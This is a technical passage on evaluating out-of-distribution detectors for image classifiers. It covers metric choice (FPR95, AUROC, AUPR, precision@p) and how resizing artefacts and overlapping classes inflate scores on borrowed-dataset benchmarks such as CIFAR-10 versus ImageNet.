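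FPR95 is still widely used, and its definition still causes confusion. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) lists it with AUROC as the most common measures for the task. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, names outliers as the positive class but measures FPR95 with 95% of ordinary inputs correctly classified. Taken literally, the false positive rate would then be 5% for every detector, so the reported figure is presumably the miss rate, the share of outliers that go undetected. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of outliers mistaken for ordinary inputs, but then says it indicates how prone the model is to false alarms, which are the opposite error. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should check how each evaluation code sets its threshold.

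### Choosing a threshold without the outliers

The threshold needed to reach a given recall depends on the outliers in the test set. Detectors A and B give ordinary inputs the same scores, so we can treat B's outlier scores as A's scores on a second kind of outlier. Reaching 80% recall requires a threshold of 0.55 on the first kind and 0.82 on the second. A developer who tested only on the second kind and chose 0.82 would catch 40% of the first.

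The threshold that accepts 90% of ordinary inputs is the same for both kinds of outlier. A developer can therefore control the false-alarm rate in use, as long as the ordinary inputs don't change, but can't control the recall. At this threshold, recall is 60% on the first kind and 80% on the second, and it could be zero on a third.

Benchmarks that report precision or false-alarm rates at fixed recall often hide this difficulty by choosing a new threshold for each outlier set, a practice Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticised. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) added a test that pools five outlier sets and uses one threshold for all of them. They considered this test the closest to real-world use. Their own detector adds a branch to the classifier that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, the network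 can lower this confidence to get a hint at the right answer, but it is penalised for doing so.

The table shows this detector's results with house numbers as the ordinary data. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs. The detection error is the lowest average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate over all thresholds.

| Outlier set | Images | Miss rate, accepting 95% of ordinary inputs | Detection error |
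|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 10,000 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 10,000 | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 10,000 | 14.0% | 8.4% |
| LSUN, resized | 10,000 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| iSUN, resized | 8,925 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Average, weighted by size | | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| All five pooled | 48,925 | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The pooled miss rate is the weighted average of the miss rates for the five sets, because the ordinary inputs had already fixed the same threshold for all of them. Pooling raises the detection error, because the five sets must now share one threshold instead of each using its best one. Pooling therefore makes a test stricter only for measures that use outliers to choose the threshold. It also hides the worst case, since the pooled miss rate was 4.2% but the rate for cropped LSUN was 14.0%.

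DeVries and Taylor also proposed a way to set the threshold when no outliers are available. They use the classifier's mistakes as stand-ins for outliers, choosing the threshold that best separates correctly labeled from mislabeled inputs in ordinary data held out from training. Compared with a threshold chosen on real outliers, this raised their detector's error on CIFAR-10 against the pooled sets from 9.7% to 10.6% for one network and from 10.9% to 12.7% for another. The substitute threshold flagged more inputs than the best threshold in every test. It may do much worse on outliers that the classifier labels confidently, because these don't resemble the classifier's mistakes.

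### Guaranteeing a level of recall

Under some conditions, a developer can set a threshold that guarantees a chosen recall without any labelled outliers. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for doing this, motivated by surveys of freshwater insects in which a scientist examines every flagged specimen and can estimate how many belong to unfamiliar species. The method needs a clean data set that contains only known classes and an unlabelled mixture in which a share α of the inputs are outliers.

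For any score x, let G(x) be the share of inputs that score at or below it. The mixture combines ordinary inputs and outliers in known proportions, so

G_mix(x) = (1 − α) · G_ord(x) + α · G_out(x)

The clean set provides an estimate of G_ord and the mixture an estimate of G_mix. The one unknown is G_out, the share of outliers that a threshold just above x would miss:

G_out(x) = [G_mix(x) − (1 − α) · G_ord(x)] / α

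Suppose outliers make up 10% of the mixture, and that 90% of the clean inputs and 81.5% of the mixture score at or below x. Then G_out(x) is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.05, so a detector with its threshold at x would catch 95% of outliers. The method picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is no more than a chosen q, which keeps false alarms as low as possible.

Because of the division by α, small errors in the estimates become large ones. If the second figure had been 82%, the estimated miss rate would have been 10% instead of 5%. Liu and colleagues proved that recall will be at least 1 − q − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each set contains n inputs, where

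n > ½ · ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

When q, ε and δ are all 0.05, recall is guaranteed to be at least 90% with 95% probability. This guarantee requires about 7,900 inputs in each set if outliers make up 50% of the mixture, 315,000 if they make up 10%, and 35 million if they make up 1%. Rare outliers therefore make it harder to guarantee recall, as well as to achieve good precision.

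Liu and colleagues found that less data is enough in practice. In simulations with a target of 98% recall and outliers making up 1% of the mixture, average recall was 71% with 100 inputs in each set and 93% with 10,000. When outliers made up 10% of the mixture, average recall with 10,000 inputs was 97.5%.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, which depend on the quality of the detector. On six standard datasets with a target of 95% recall, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% and was higher on the two image datasets, especially MNIST. If 1 input in 10 were an outlier and recall were 95%, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would give a precision of 75%, and a rate of 26.9% would give 28%.

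The method also requires some knowledge of α. An upper bound is enough if outliers tend to score higher than ordinary inputs, but a loose bound can cause many more false alarms. Overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised recall by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by up to 34.

The method also makes a stronger assumption, that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their prevalence may change. Liu and colleagues consider this reasonable for an insect survey but inappropriate when an adversary chooses the inputs. The developer therefore still needs a sample of the outliers that the detector will encounter, even though the method removes the need for labels.

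### Average precision and AUPR

Precision at one recall leaves out the rest of the detector's behaviour. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and AUPR is the area under it. A common way to compute the area is average precision: go down the ranking from the highest score, note the precision each time an outlier appears, and average the results. For detector A:

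| Outlier's score | Outliers flagged | All inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |

The average is 0.81. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.88, but detector B's average is 0.89 because it ranks four outliers above every ordinary input.

A detector whose scores carry no information flags the same share of outliers as of ordinary inputs, so its precision at any threshold is about the prevalence of outliers. The chance level of AUPR is therefore the prevalence, which is 0.33 in this test set and would be 0.01 if 1 input in 100 were an outlier. If every ordinary input in the test set appeared ten times, A's AUPR would fall from 0.81 to 0.51 and B's from 0.89 to 0.82.

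Papers often report two versions, AUPR-Out with outliers as the positive class and AUPR-In with ordinary inputs as the positive class. AUPR-In averages the precision at each ordinary input, counting up from the lowest outlier score. A has the higher AUPR-In, 0.95 to B's 0.93, although B has the higher AUPR-Out. The one outlier that B ranks among the most ordinary inputs reduces the average more when the count starts from the lowest scores.

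DeVries and Taylor's pooled test shows the effect of prevalence on a real network. The detector uses the maximum softmax probability, and CIFAR-10 is the ordinary data.

| Outlier set | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 50% | 91.0% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| LSUN, resized | 50% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| iSUN, resized | 47% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
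| All five sets pooled | 83% | 92.9% | 73.3% | 98.1% |

In the pooled test, AUROC stays within the range of its values on the individual sets, while AUPR-In falls by more than 15 points and AUPR-Out rises by more than 5. Most of these changes come from having five times as many outliers. *OpenMIBOOD* combines AUPR-In and AUPR-Out by taking their harmonic mean, but this also changes with the proportion of outliers.

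Škvára and colleagues give two reasons why AUPR is awkward for anomaly detection. The precision-recall curve has at most one recall value for each outlier, so a test set with few outliers gives a coarse estimate. AUPR also depends on the proportion of outliers in the test set, so they consider an analysis based on it useless when the true prevalence is unknown.

### Precision at a set prevalence

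Their alternative, precision@p, fixes the prevalence of outliers in advance. The evaluator randomly removes outliers until they make up p% of the test set, flags the p% of inputs with the highest scores, and calculates the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. A perfect detector scores 1. Precision equals recall because the number of flagged inputs equals the number of outliers. The measure suits an analyst who can check only a limited number of inputs, such as a security officer investigating daily alerts.

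To compute precision@p for detector A, we keep all ten ordinary inputs and one outlier chosen at random, a prevalence of 1 in 11, and flag only the highest-scoring input. The outlier is flagged if it scores 0.85 or 0.90, as two of the five do, so precision@p averages 0.40. For detector B it averages 0.80. A single draw gives 0 or 1, and Škvára and colleagues recommend averaging over many draws because the result is very noisy on small datasets.

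### Whether AUPR suits rare outliers

Many researchers choose AUPR because outliers are rare. Davis and Goadrich (2006) and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for precision-recall curves on imbalanced data, and Hendrycks and colleagues justify AUPR by saying that it accounts for the prevalence of anomalies. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against choosing AUPR for this reason.

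They first write both measures as averages over the outliers' scores. Using each outlier's score in turn as the threshold t, let F(t) be the false-alarm rate and Q(t) the share of all inputs flagged:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − p) · average of [F(t) / Q(t)]

For detector A, the five false-alarm rates are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their average is 0.12, and subtracting it from 1 gives the AUROC of 0.88. Dividing each rate by the share of inputs flagged gives 0, 0, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.5625, which average 0.2875. Multiplying this average by 2/3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the AUPR of 0.81.

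Apart from prevalence, which is the same for every detector on a given test set, AUPR differs from AUROC only in the division by Q(t). This gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the detector flags few inputs. Swapping the scores of A's ordinary input at 0.80 and the outlier just below it at 0.70 would raise its AUPR by 0.05. Swapping those of the ordinary input at 0.45 and the outlier at 0.40 would raise it by only 0.018. Either swap would raise AUROC by 0.02.

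McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPR and AUROC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUPR when false alarms have serious consequences and only the top-ranked items are acted on, as when a laboratory picks a few candidate molecules for expensive trials. They recommend AUROC when the application is unknown, or when misses have serious consequences, because the outliers most likely to be missed have low scores.

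They also warn that AUPR can be unfair between groups. In simulations with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%, repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved overall AUPR mainly benefited the higher-prevalence group. In one version, AUROC for the lower-prevalence group fell. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew with the difference in prevalence. A detector used in two hospitals could have the same problem if one hospital sees far more unfamiliar cases.

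Their literature search found 424 papers claiming that AUPR is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most cited source argues that precision-recall curves may be more informative. That is a different claim, because readers can use a curve to find the threshold they care about, which they can't do with only the area under it.

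One common argument for AUPR is that AUROC looks misleadingly high when outliers are rare. McDermott and colleagues agree that this can mislead readers but argue that it doesn't affect which of two detectors is better. That seems right, but rarity often pushes developers towards high thresholds, because at low ones false alarms would overwhelm the reviewers. The top of the ranking then matters most, and AUPR is a reasonable choice if the test set has a realistic prevalence, though precision@p or recall at a low false-alarm rate would measure performance there more directly. If a single missed outlier could be disastrous, AUPR gives too little weight to the lowest-scoring outliers, however rare they are.

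### Which measure suits which decision

| Situation | Measure | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can check a fixed number of inputs | Precision among the highest scores, or precision@p | Review capacity and prevalence in use |
| The system can tolerate a certain rate of false alarms | Recall at that false-alarm rate | The tolerable rate |
| The system must catch nearly all outliers | False-alarm rate and precision at a fixed high recall | Prevalence, and a sample of the outliers to expect |
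| The costs of both errors are known | Expected cost at the chosen threshold | Both costs and the prevalence |
| Only a range of false-alarm rates is known | Partial AUROC | The limits of the range |
| High scores matter most, but there is no fixed threshold | AUPR-Out | Prevalence in use |
| Researchers are comparing methods with no application in mind | AUROC | Nothing about the application |

Some developers want one number for performance at a chosen threshold. MIT's notes suggest the F-beta score for card fraud:

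F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

Values of β above 1 give recall more weight than precision. At β = 1 they count equally, and detector A scores 0.73 at a threshold of 0.50. Škvára and colleagues object that anomaly detection usually emphasizes one over the other, so β should reflect how serious each type of error is. The score also depends on the prevalence of outliers, because precision does.

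Whichever measure they choose, researchers should also publish recall and the false-alarm rate at the threshold they used. Readers can then calculate precision for any outlier prevalence they expect, which they cannot do from AUPR alone.

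## Using one dataset as outliers for another: CIFAR-10 against ImageNet

Every measure described so far needs a set of outliers, and researchers usually get one by borrowing a second dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and ImageNet as the source of outliers, they proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
2. Take its 10,000 test images as the ordinary inputs.
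3. Shrink a set of ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, or cut patches of that size out of them.
4. Label all of these images as outliers.
5. Compute the detector's outlier score for both sets and report the AUROC.

Each image's label depends only on which dataset it came from, so nobody has to inspect the images. The AUROC measures how well the detector separates the two datasets, whatever difference it relies on. Researchers want that difference to be the classes, but the datasets may share some classes. The images may also carry traces of resizing, and each dataset has other distinctive features unrelated to class.

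### How the practice became standard

Hendrycks and Gimpel followed this procedure in 2016, using scene photographs from SUN instead of ImageNet. They resized images where necessary. They also tested on random noise, for which the AUROC was 97%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they used handwritten characters, printed letters and black-and-white CIFAR-10 images as outliers. One of their stated aims was to give the field standard tasks and measures, and they offered images from other datasets as one source of outliers.

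Liang and colleagues built the test sets that many later papers used. They started with 10,000 test images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and 10,000 LSUN images of ten kinds of scene. From each they made one set by cutting out random patches and another by shrinking whole images. They added shrunken iSUN scenes and two kinds of random noise. The table gives their AUROCs for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

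| Outlier set | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| iSUN, resized | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Uniform noise | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 97.5% | 100.0% |

ODIN had some help, since Liang and colleagues tuned its settings on 1,000 images held out from each outlier set.

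The practice spread because it was easy to copy. The datasets were public, the outliers needed no manual labeling, and anyone with a new detector could run it on the same files and compare the result with published figures. DeVries and Taylor used the same five photographic sets a year later, and Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, describe the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets as among the most popular benchmarks for the task. By 2022 the scores had little room left to rise. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the OpenOOD benchmark, report that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, so that an improvement from 99.2% to 99.4% was no longer worth much.

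### Processing traces

Shrinking a photograph replaces each group of old pixels with one new pixel. The crudest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one old pixel and discards the others, which turns fine detail into jagged noise. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos interpolation give smoother results by taking weighted averages of nearby pixels.

Tack and colleagues noticed that the resized LSUN and ImageNet images contained artificial noise from faulty resizing. To find out how much this noise gave away, they wrote a detector that uses no neural network. It first computes an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences between adjacent pixel values:

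TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all adjacent pairs i, j

The outlier score, which they call the smoothness score, is the distance between this number and its average over the M training images:

s(x) = |TV(x) − (1/M) Σₘ TV(xₘ)|

For example, a patch of four grey pixels, with 0.50 and 0.52 above 0.51 and 0.53, has adjacent differences of 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so its total variation, the sum of their squares, is 0.001. A noisier patch, with 0.50 and 0.60 above 0.55 and 0.40, has a total variation of 0.075. If training patches average 0.002, the smooth patch scores 0.001 and the noisy one 0.073, their distances from that average.

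This score has no information about what a picture shows, yet it reached an AUROC of 90.5% on the resized ImageNet set and 95.7% on resized LSUN. Tack and colleagues then made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing routine, and the score's AUROC fell to about chance. The table compares the score with several real detectors. The last three learn from CIFAR-10 images without class labels.

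| Detector | LSUN, resized | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, resized | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Rotation | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Rotation and translation | 92.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

The rotation detectors train a network to recognise how an image has been rotated (or shifted, in the second version) and treat poor performance on that task as a sign of an outlier. CSI trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to rotated copies. It scores an image by how closely its features match those of the nearest training image and by the magnitude of its own features.

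On both original sets, the smoothness score did better than the maximum softmax probability of a trained classifier. Both rotation detectors also beat the maximum softmax probability on the resized ImageNet set, but they did worse than it on the corrected set. The softmax score's performance fell by less than one point after the correction, so it seems to have relied very little on the noise.

Tack and colleagues also selected new photographs for the corrected sets, so resizing is not the only difference from the originals. Their ImageNet set leaves out airliners, ambulances, parking meters and schooners to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10. The change of classes could hardly explain the fall in the smoothness score, but it could account for part of the other detectors' declines.

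Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, ran a cleaner test by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN images with four interpolation methods and changing nothing else. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate when the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, followed by the AUROC.

| Interpolation | Maximum softmax probability | Gram matrices | AMP |
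|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 41.5%, 94.0% | 1.8%, 99.2% | 7.1%, 98.4% |
| Bilinear | 47.8%, 91.6% | 46.2%, 90.7% | 13.0%, 97.4% |
| Bicubic | 45.5%, 92.2% | 49.0%, 90.6% | 13.9%, 97.2% |
| Lanczos | 45.3%, 92.4% | 46.3%, 91.3% | 14.3%, 97.2% |

The Gram-matrix detector flags images that produce unusual correlations among a network's internal features. Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested it on scenes resized with different interpolation methods, and they consider nearest-neighbour the closest to the resized LSUN set in common use. With that method, it missed fewer than 2% of the scenes, the best result of any detector they tested. With bicubic interpolation it missed 49%, more than the softmax baseline. The photographs were the same, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from the resizing. AMP, Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method, measures how much a classifier's predictions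 for an image vary when the classifier receives the image as a difference from various training images. AMP's miss rate doubled with bicubic interpolation, but it stayed well ahead.

Cropping avoids interpolation, but a patch cut from a large photograph may show only some fur or a piece of wall, while a CIFAR-10 image shows a whole object. Liang and colleagues measured the distance between datasets with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are within each dataset with how similar they are across the two. The cropped sets tended to be further from CIFAR-100 than the resized ones, and they were easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, ODIN's AUROC was 97.1% on cropped Tiny ImageNet and 90.7% on the resized version.

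### Shared classes

ImageNet also contains many of the same kinds of animals as CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet has tabby, Egyptian and Persian cats, six breeds of dog, including golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, and frogs and birds. The standard procedure labels all of these as outliers, so a detector that correctly treats a golden retriever as a dog is penalized.

Yang and colleagues corrected the labels in their semantically coherent OOD benchmark (SC-OOD). They first found the classes in each outlier dataset that match a CIFAR-10 class and marked all their images as ordinary. They then searched the remaining classes for individual images that show a known class, such as a dog in a photograph labeled as something else. They relabeled as ordinary 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images and 1,305 of 36,500 images from Places365, a collection of scenes. They relabeled only 2 of 10,000 images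 from LSUN and none from CIFAR-100 or the house-number and texture datasets.

These counts put a ceiling on what an ideal detector could score on the original labels. Suppose a detector responds only to class and never makes a mistake. It would score 8,793 of the Tiny ImageNet images above every CIFAR-10 image. The other 1,207 would get the same range of scores as CIFAR-10 images and come out ahead in half of the comparisons:

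AUROC = 0.8793 × 1 + 0.1207 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

A detector can reach an AUROC above 94% only by separating images of known classes from CIFAR-10 images of the same classes. Yang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 99.5% to 99.9% for three published detectors on the original labels, which is evidence that the detectors were responding to something other than class.

The same three detectors did much worse on the relabelled benchmark. The miss rates below are for a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs.

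| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, SC-OOD | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, SC-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 99.8% | 88.8% | 0.46% | 55.0% |
| Energy | 99.5% | 90.4% | 1.56% | 50.6% |
| MCD | 99.9% | 88.9% | 0.01% | 68.6% |

The energy detector combines all of a classifier's logits into one score. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree about a supplied set of outlier images.

Relabelling can raise the miss rate this far even for a detector that separates Tiny ImageNet from CIFAR-10 perfectly, if its scores don't otherwise depend on class. After relabelling there are 11,207 ordinary images, and the threshold has to accept 95% of them, or 10,647. These are all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 647 of the 1,207 relabelled ones, which is 54% of the relabelled images. Since the detector scores relabelled images like the rest of Tiny ImageNet, it also accepts about 54% of the remaining outliers.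 ODIN and the energy detector came close to this miss rate.

The same imaginary detector would have an AUROC of 94.6%, though, which is higher than the measured values. Relabelling alone could not have lowered ODIN's AUROC from 99.8% to below about 89.0%, even if ODIN had scored every relabelled image above every remaining outlier. It fell to 88.8%, so something else must have changed too. Anirudh and Thiagarajan say that SC-OOD also removed resizing artefacts, which would explain the rest of the fall, so both faults probably contributed.

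The 2022 OpenOOD benchmark removes the overlapping images. For CIFAR-10 it removes the same 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, and for CIFAR-100 it removes 2,502 from Tiny ImageNet. Removing the images tests only whether a detector catches unfamiliar classes, while relabelling them as in-distribution also tests whether it accepts familiar classes from an unfamiliar source. Relabelling is the better test if you think a detector should ignore covariate shift, but a low score could then mean either that the detector misses unfamiliar classes or that it rejects familiar ones from an unfamiliar source.

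Overlap can also make a classifier less accurate if the outliers are used in training. When Yang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet's training images as outliers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9%. They attribute the drop to the images that belong to CIFAR-10 classes, since treating these as outliers trains the network to make less confident predictions for some cats and dogs.

### Recognising the collection

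Even if an evaluator resizes every image properly and removes every shared class, the datasets may still differ in what people chose to photograph, how they framed it and where the images came from. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026), Torralba and Efros first tested for such differences in 2011 with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on basic visual features to identify which of 12 well-known datasets an image came from. It did far better than chance, which they attributed to differences in scene content, photographic style and framing.

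Larger and more varied datasets haven't made it much harder to tell which dataset an image comes from. Liu and He repeated the test with three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp, and their network got 84.7% right, where guessing would get 33.3%. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out what information identifies an image's dataset by training networks on altered versions of the images, each of which keeps only some of the information.

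| What the network receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Image compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Outlines of edges | 71.0% |
| Map of which object is where | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description in words | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the collections differ considerably in content. The autoencoder should remove many traces of compression and resolution, yet accuracy fell by less than five points. They also found more outdoor scenes and people in YFCC, and more digital graphics in DataComp.

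Saleknia and Sabokrou dispute this kind of reading. They were struck by the results of Liu and He's study with people, in which 20 experts averaged 45.4% while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. If the task depended on understanding the pictures, the experts should have done better. They noticed that the three collections have quite different original resolutions, and that shrinking every image to the same size leaves traces of the size it had before. They tested this explanation in several ways:

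- They generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave 1,000 of them to three trained networks. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC.
- They shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again before training, to blur the traces of earlier resizing. Accuracy fell from between 84% and 87% to between 68% and 72%.
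- They shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted one version from the other, keeping only what resizing had changed. Networks trained on these residual images did better than on the originals, at 88% to 89%.

To measure differences in content, they took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar features to different crops of an image. They sorted the images into three clusters by these features and matched the clusters to the collections. The best match was right for only 47% of images, which they describe as close to chance.

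The texture experiment is strong evidence that the networks use resolution. The other results are harder to interpret. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels also destroys real detail, and the residual images contain edges and textures from the photograph itself. The clustering result depends on what the clusters capture. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple linear classifier on the same DINOv2 features, it identified the right collection 67% of the time, so the features do contain information about the source, even though the images don't cluster mainly by source. Zeng and colleagues got 64% accuracy from one-sentence descriptions, which contain no pixels, so the collections must really differ in content, although accuracy on the original images exaggerates the differences.

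The dispute matters less for outlier tests, because a detector could separate CIFAR-10 from ImageNet by traces of resolution or by photographic style, and neither would show that it recognises an unfamiliar class. The networks in these studies learned from images of every collection, labelled by source, while an outlier detector usually learns from CIFAR-10 alone. The studies therefore show that the clues exist, but tests like the change of interpolation are needed to show that a given detector uses them.

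### CIFAR-100, house numbers and ImageNet compared

The other common outlier sets for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Tack and colleagues collected results that allow a comparison. The two Glow rows are results from a density model, which learns to estimate how probable an image is. The last row is CSI trained with class labels and averaged over four rotations.

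| Detector | SVHN | ImageNet, resized | ImageNet, corrected | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 85.9% | 90.5% | 52.8% | 52.1% |
| Glow, likelihood | 8.3% | 66.3% | not given | 58.2% |
| Glow, adjusted for complexity | 95.0% | 71.6% | not given | 73.6% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.6% | 88.3% | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| CSI with labels | 97.9% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 92.2% |

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, shares no classes with CIFAR-10, so none of its images need relabeling. But a detector that uses only pixel differences reaches an AUROC of 86% on it, less than three points below that of the maximum softmax probability. A detector can therefore score well on SVHN with very little ability to recognize objects.

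Without correction, CIFAR-100 is the strictest of the three sets. Its images have the same size and format as CIFAR-10's, the smoothness score does little better than guessing, and Yang and colleagues found no images to relabel. The corrected ImageNet set gives similar results, with AUROCs within two points of CIFAR-100's for both classifiers trained with labels.

Later scores follow the same pattern. In 2022 Anirudh and Thiagarajan's detector reached 98.1% on SVHN and 90.2% on CIFAR-100, with different networks. The 2026 CLIP-based detector mentioned earlier scored 91.8% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on handwritten digits. These detectors were trained very differently, so the figures don't measure progress precisely. But they suggest that CIFAR-100, unlike digits and house numbers, can still distinguish good detectors from better ones.

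### When a detector fails an easy pair

Glow's AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN is the most informative number in the table. It means that Glow scored the house number as more ordinary than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 92% of pairs. PixelCNN++, another density model, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, got the same AUROC. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that density models trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images. This is surprising because density models estimate how probable each image is under the training distribution, so they seem well suited to finding outliers.

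Wrong labels or similarity between the two datasets can't explain this result, because a house number is clearly not an airplane or a frog. The failure showed that an image can have high likelihood under these models without resembling the training data, and it led researchers to look for better scores.

One of these, input complexity, adjusts the likelihood for how simple the image is. It raised PixelCNN++'s AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 92.9%. But on CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose only from 52.6% to 53.5%, and on the resized ImageNet set it fell from 64.2% to 58.9%. Testing only on SVHN would therefore have made the problem look solved.

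Failing an easy pair is therefore much stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that detectors which recognise unfamiliar classes pass an easy pair 99% of the time, and detectors which respond only to differences between collections pass 95% of the time. A pass barely changes the odds that a detector is of the first kind, multiplying them by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, while a failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

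A harder pair of datasets is more useful because the two kinds of detector should get different results on it. The smoothness score gives an idea of how well a pair separates them. On resized LSUN, smoothness alone, with no knowledge of classes, gets 95.7%, so even an excellent score there is weak evidence that a detector uses anything more. On CIFAR-100 it gets 52.1%, so a detector that gets 92% must be using something other than smoothness.

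### The case for keeping such pairs

Borrowed datasets are still useful despite these faults. They need no new labels, and anyone can download them and repeat a published test exactly, which is hard to do with private data from a real application. The tests are also easy to run, so a researcher can check a new detector against half a dozen outlier sets before trying anything more careful. A check like this revealed the failure of density models, and it also reveals ordinary mistakes such as a score with the wrong sign.

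Flawed outlier sets sometimes still rank detectors correctly. Tack and colleagues compared four detectors that learn without labels. Correcting the LSUN and ImageNet images lowered every score but did not change the detectors' ranking on either set.

If a detector should also flag covariate shift, as in the view described earlier, then separating CIFAR-10 dogs from ImageNet dogs is part of what it should do.

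This last argument is weakest for CIFAR-10, because the difference it rewards may be an artifact of the resizing code that would not occur in use. The argument from ranking also has exceptions, such as the Gram-matrix detector that went from best to near the bottom when the interpolation changed. These pairs are still a very good first check, but an AUROC of 99% on one of them does not prove that a detector recognises unfamiliar classes.

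### Controls

The easiest control is a baseline that uses only pixel statistics. An evaluator can compute the smoothness score for every outlier set and report its AUROC beside the detector's. Average colour could also serve as a baseline, since Zeng and colleagues found that it carries some information about the source dataset. If such a baseline gets 90%, the dataset pair can't show much about how well a detector recognises new classes. A baseline near 50% is reassuring but doesn't rule out subtler differences between the datasets, because a neural network can use patterns that total variation misses.

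Identical processing means using the same file format, interpolation method and normalisation for ordinary inputs and outliers. Yang and colleagues complain in the OpenOOD paper that even papers using the same benchmark often prepare its images differently. Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments suggest that running the same code on both sets isn't quite enough, because an image shrunk from 640 pixels and one enlarged from 100 will have different resizing artefacts. CIFAR-10 makes this harder to correct because its images are available only at 32 by 32 pixels, so an evaluator can't reprocess them from larger originals. An evaluator can instead repeat the test with several interpolation methods, as Anirudh and Thiagarajan did, and distrust any detector whose score changes a lot.

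Removing shared classes requires checking both the class names and the images themselves, because checking names alone misses many overlapping images. Tiny ImageNet has about 50 test images per class, so its nine cat and dog classes account for only about 450 of the 1,207 images that Yang and colleagues relabelled. The rest came from other matching classes and from images containing a known class.

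The removed images are useful for a separate test. A detector that responds only to class should give ImageNet dogs about the same scores as CIFAR-10 dogs, so the AUROC between the two groups should be near 50%. If it is 90%, the detector is responding mainly to which dataset an image came from, and its high AUROC on the real outliers may not show that it detects new classes. This comparison works best within one class at a time, because some classes get higher outlier scores than others.

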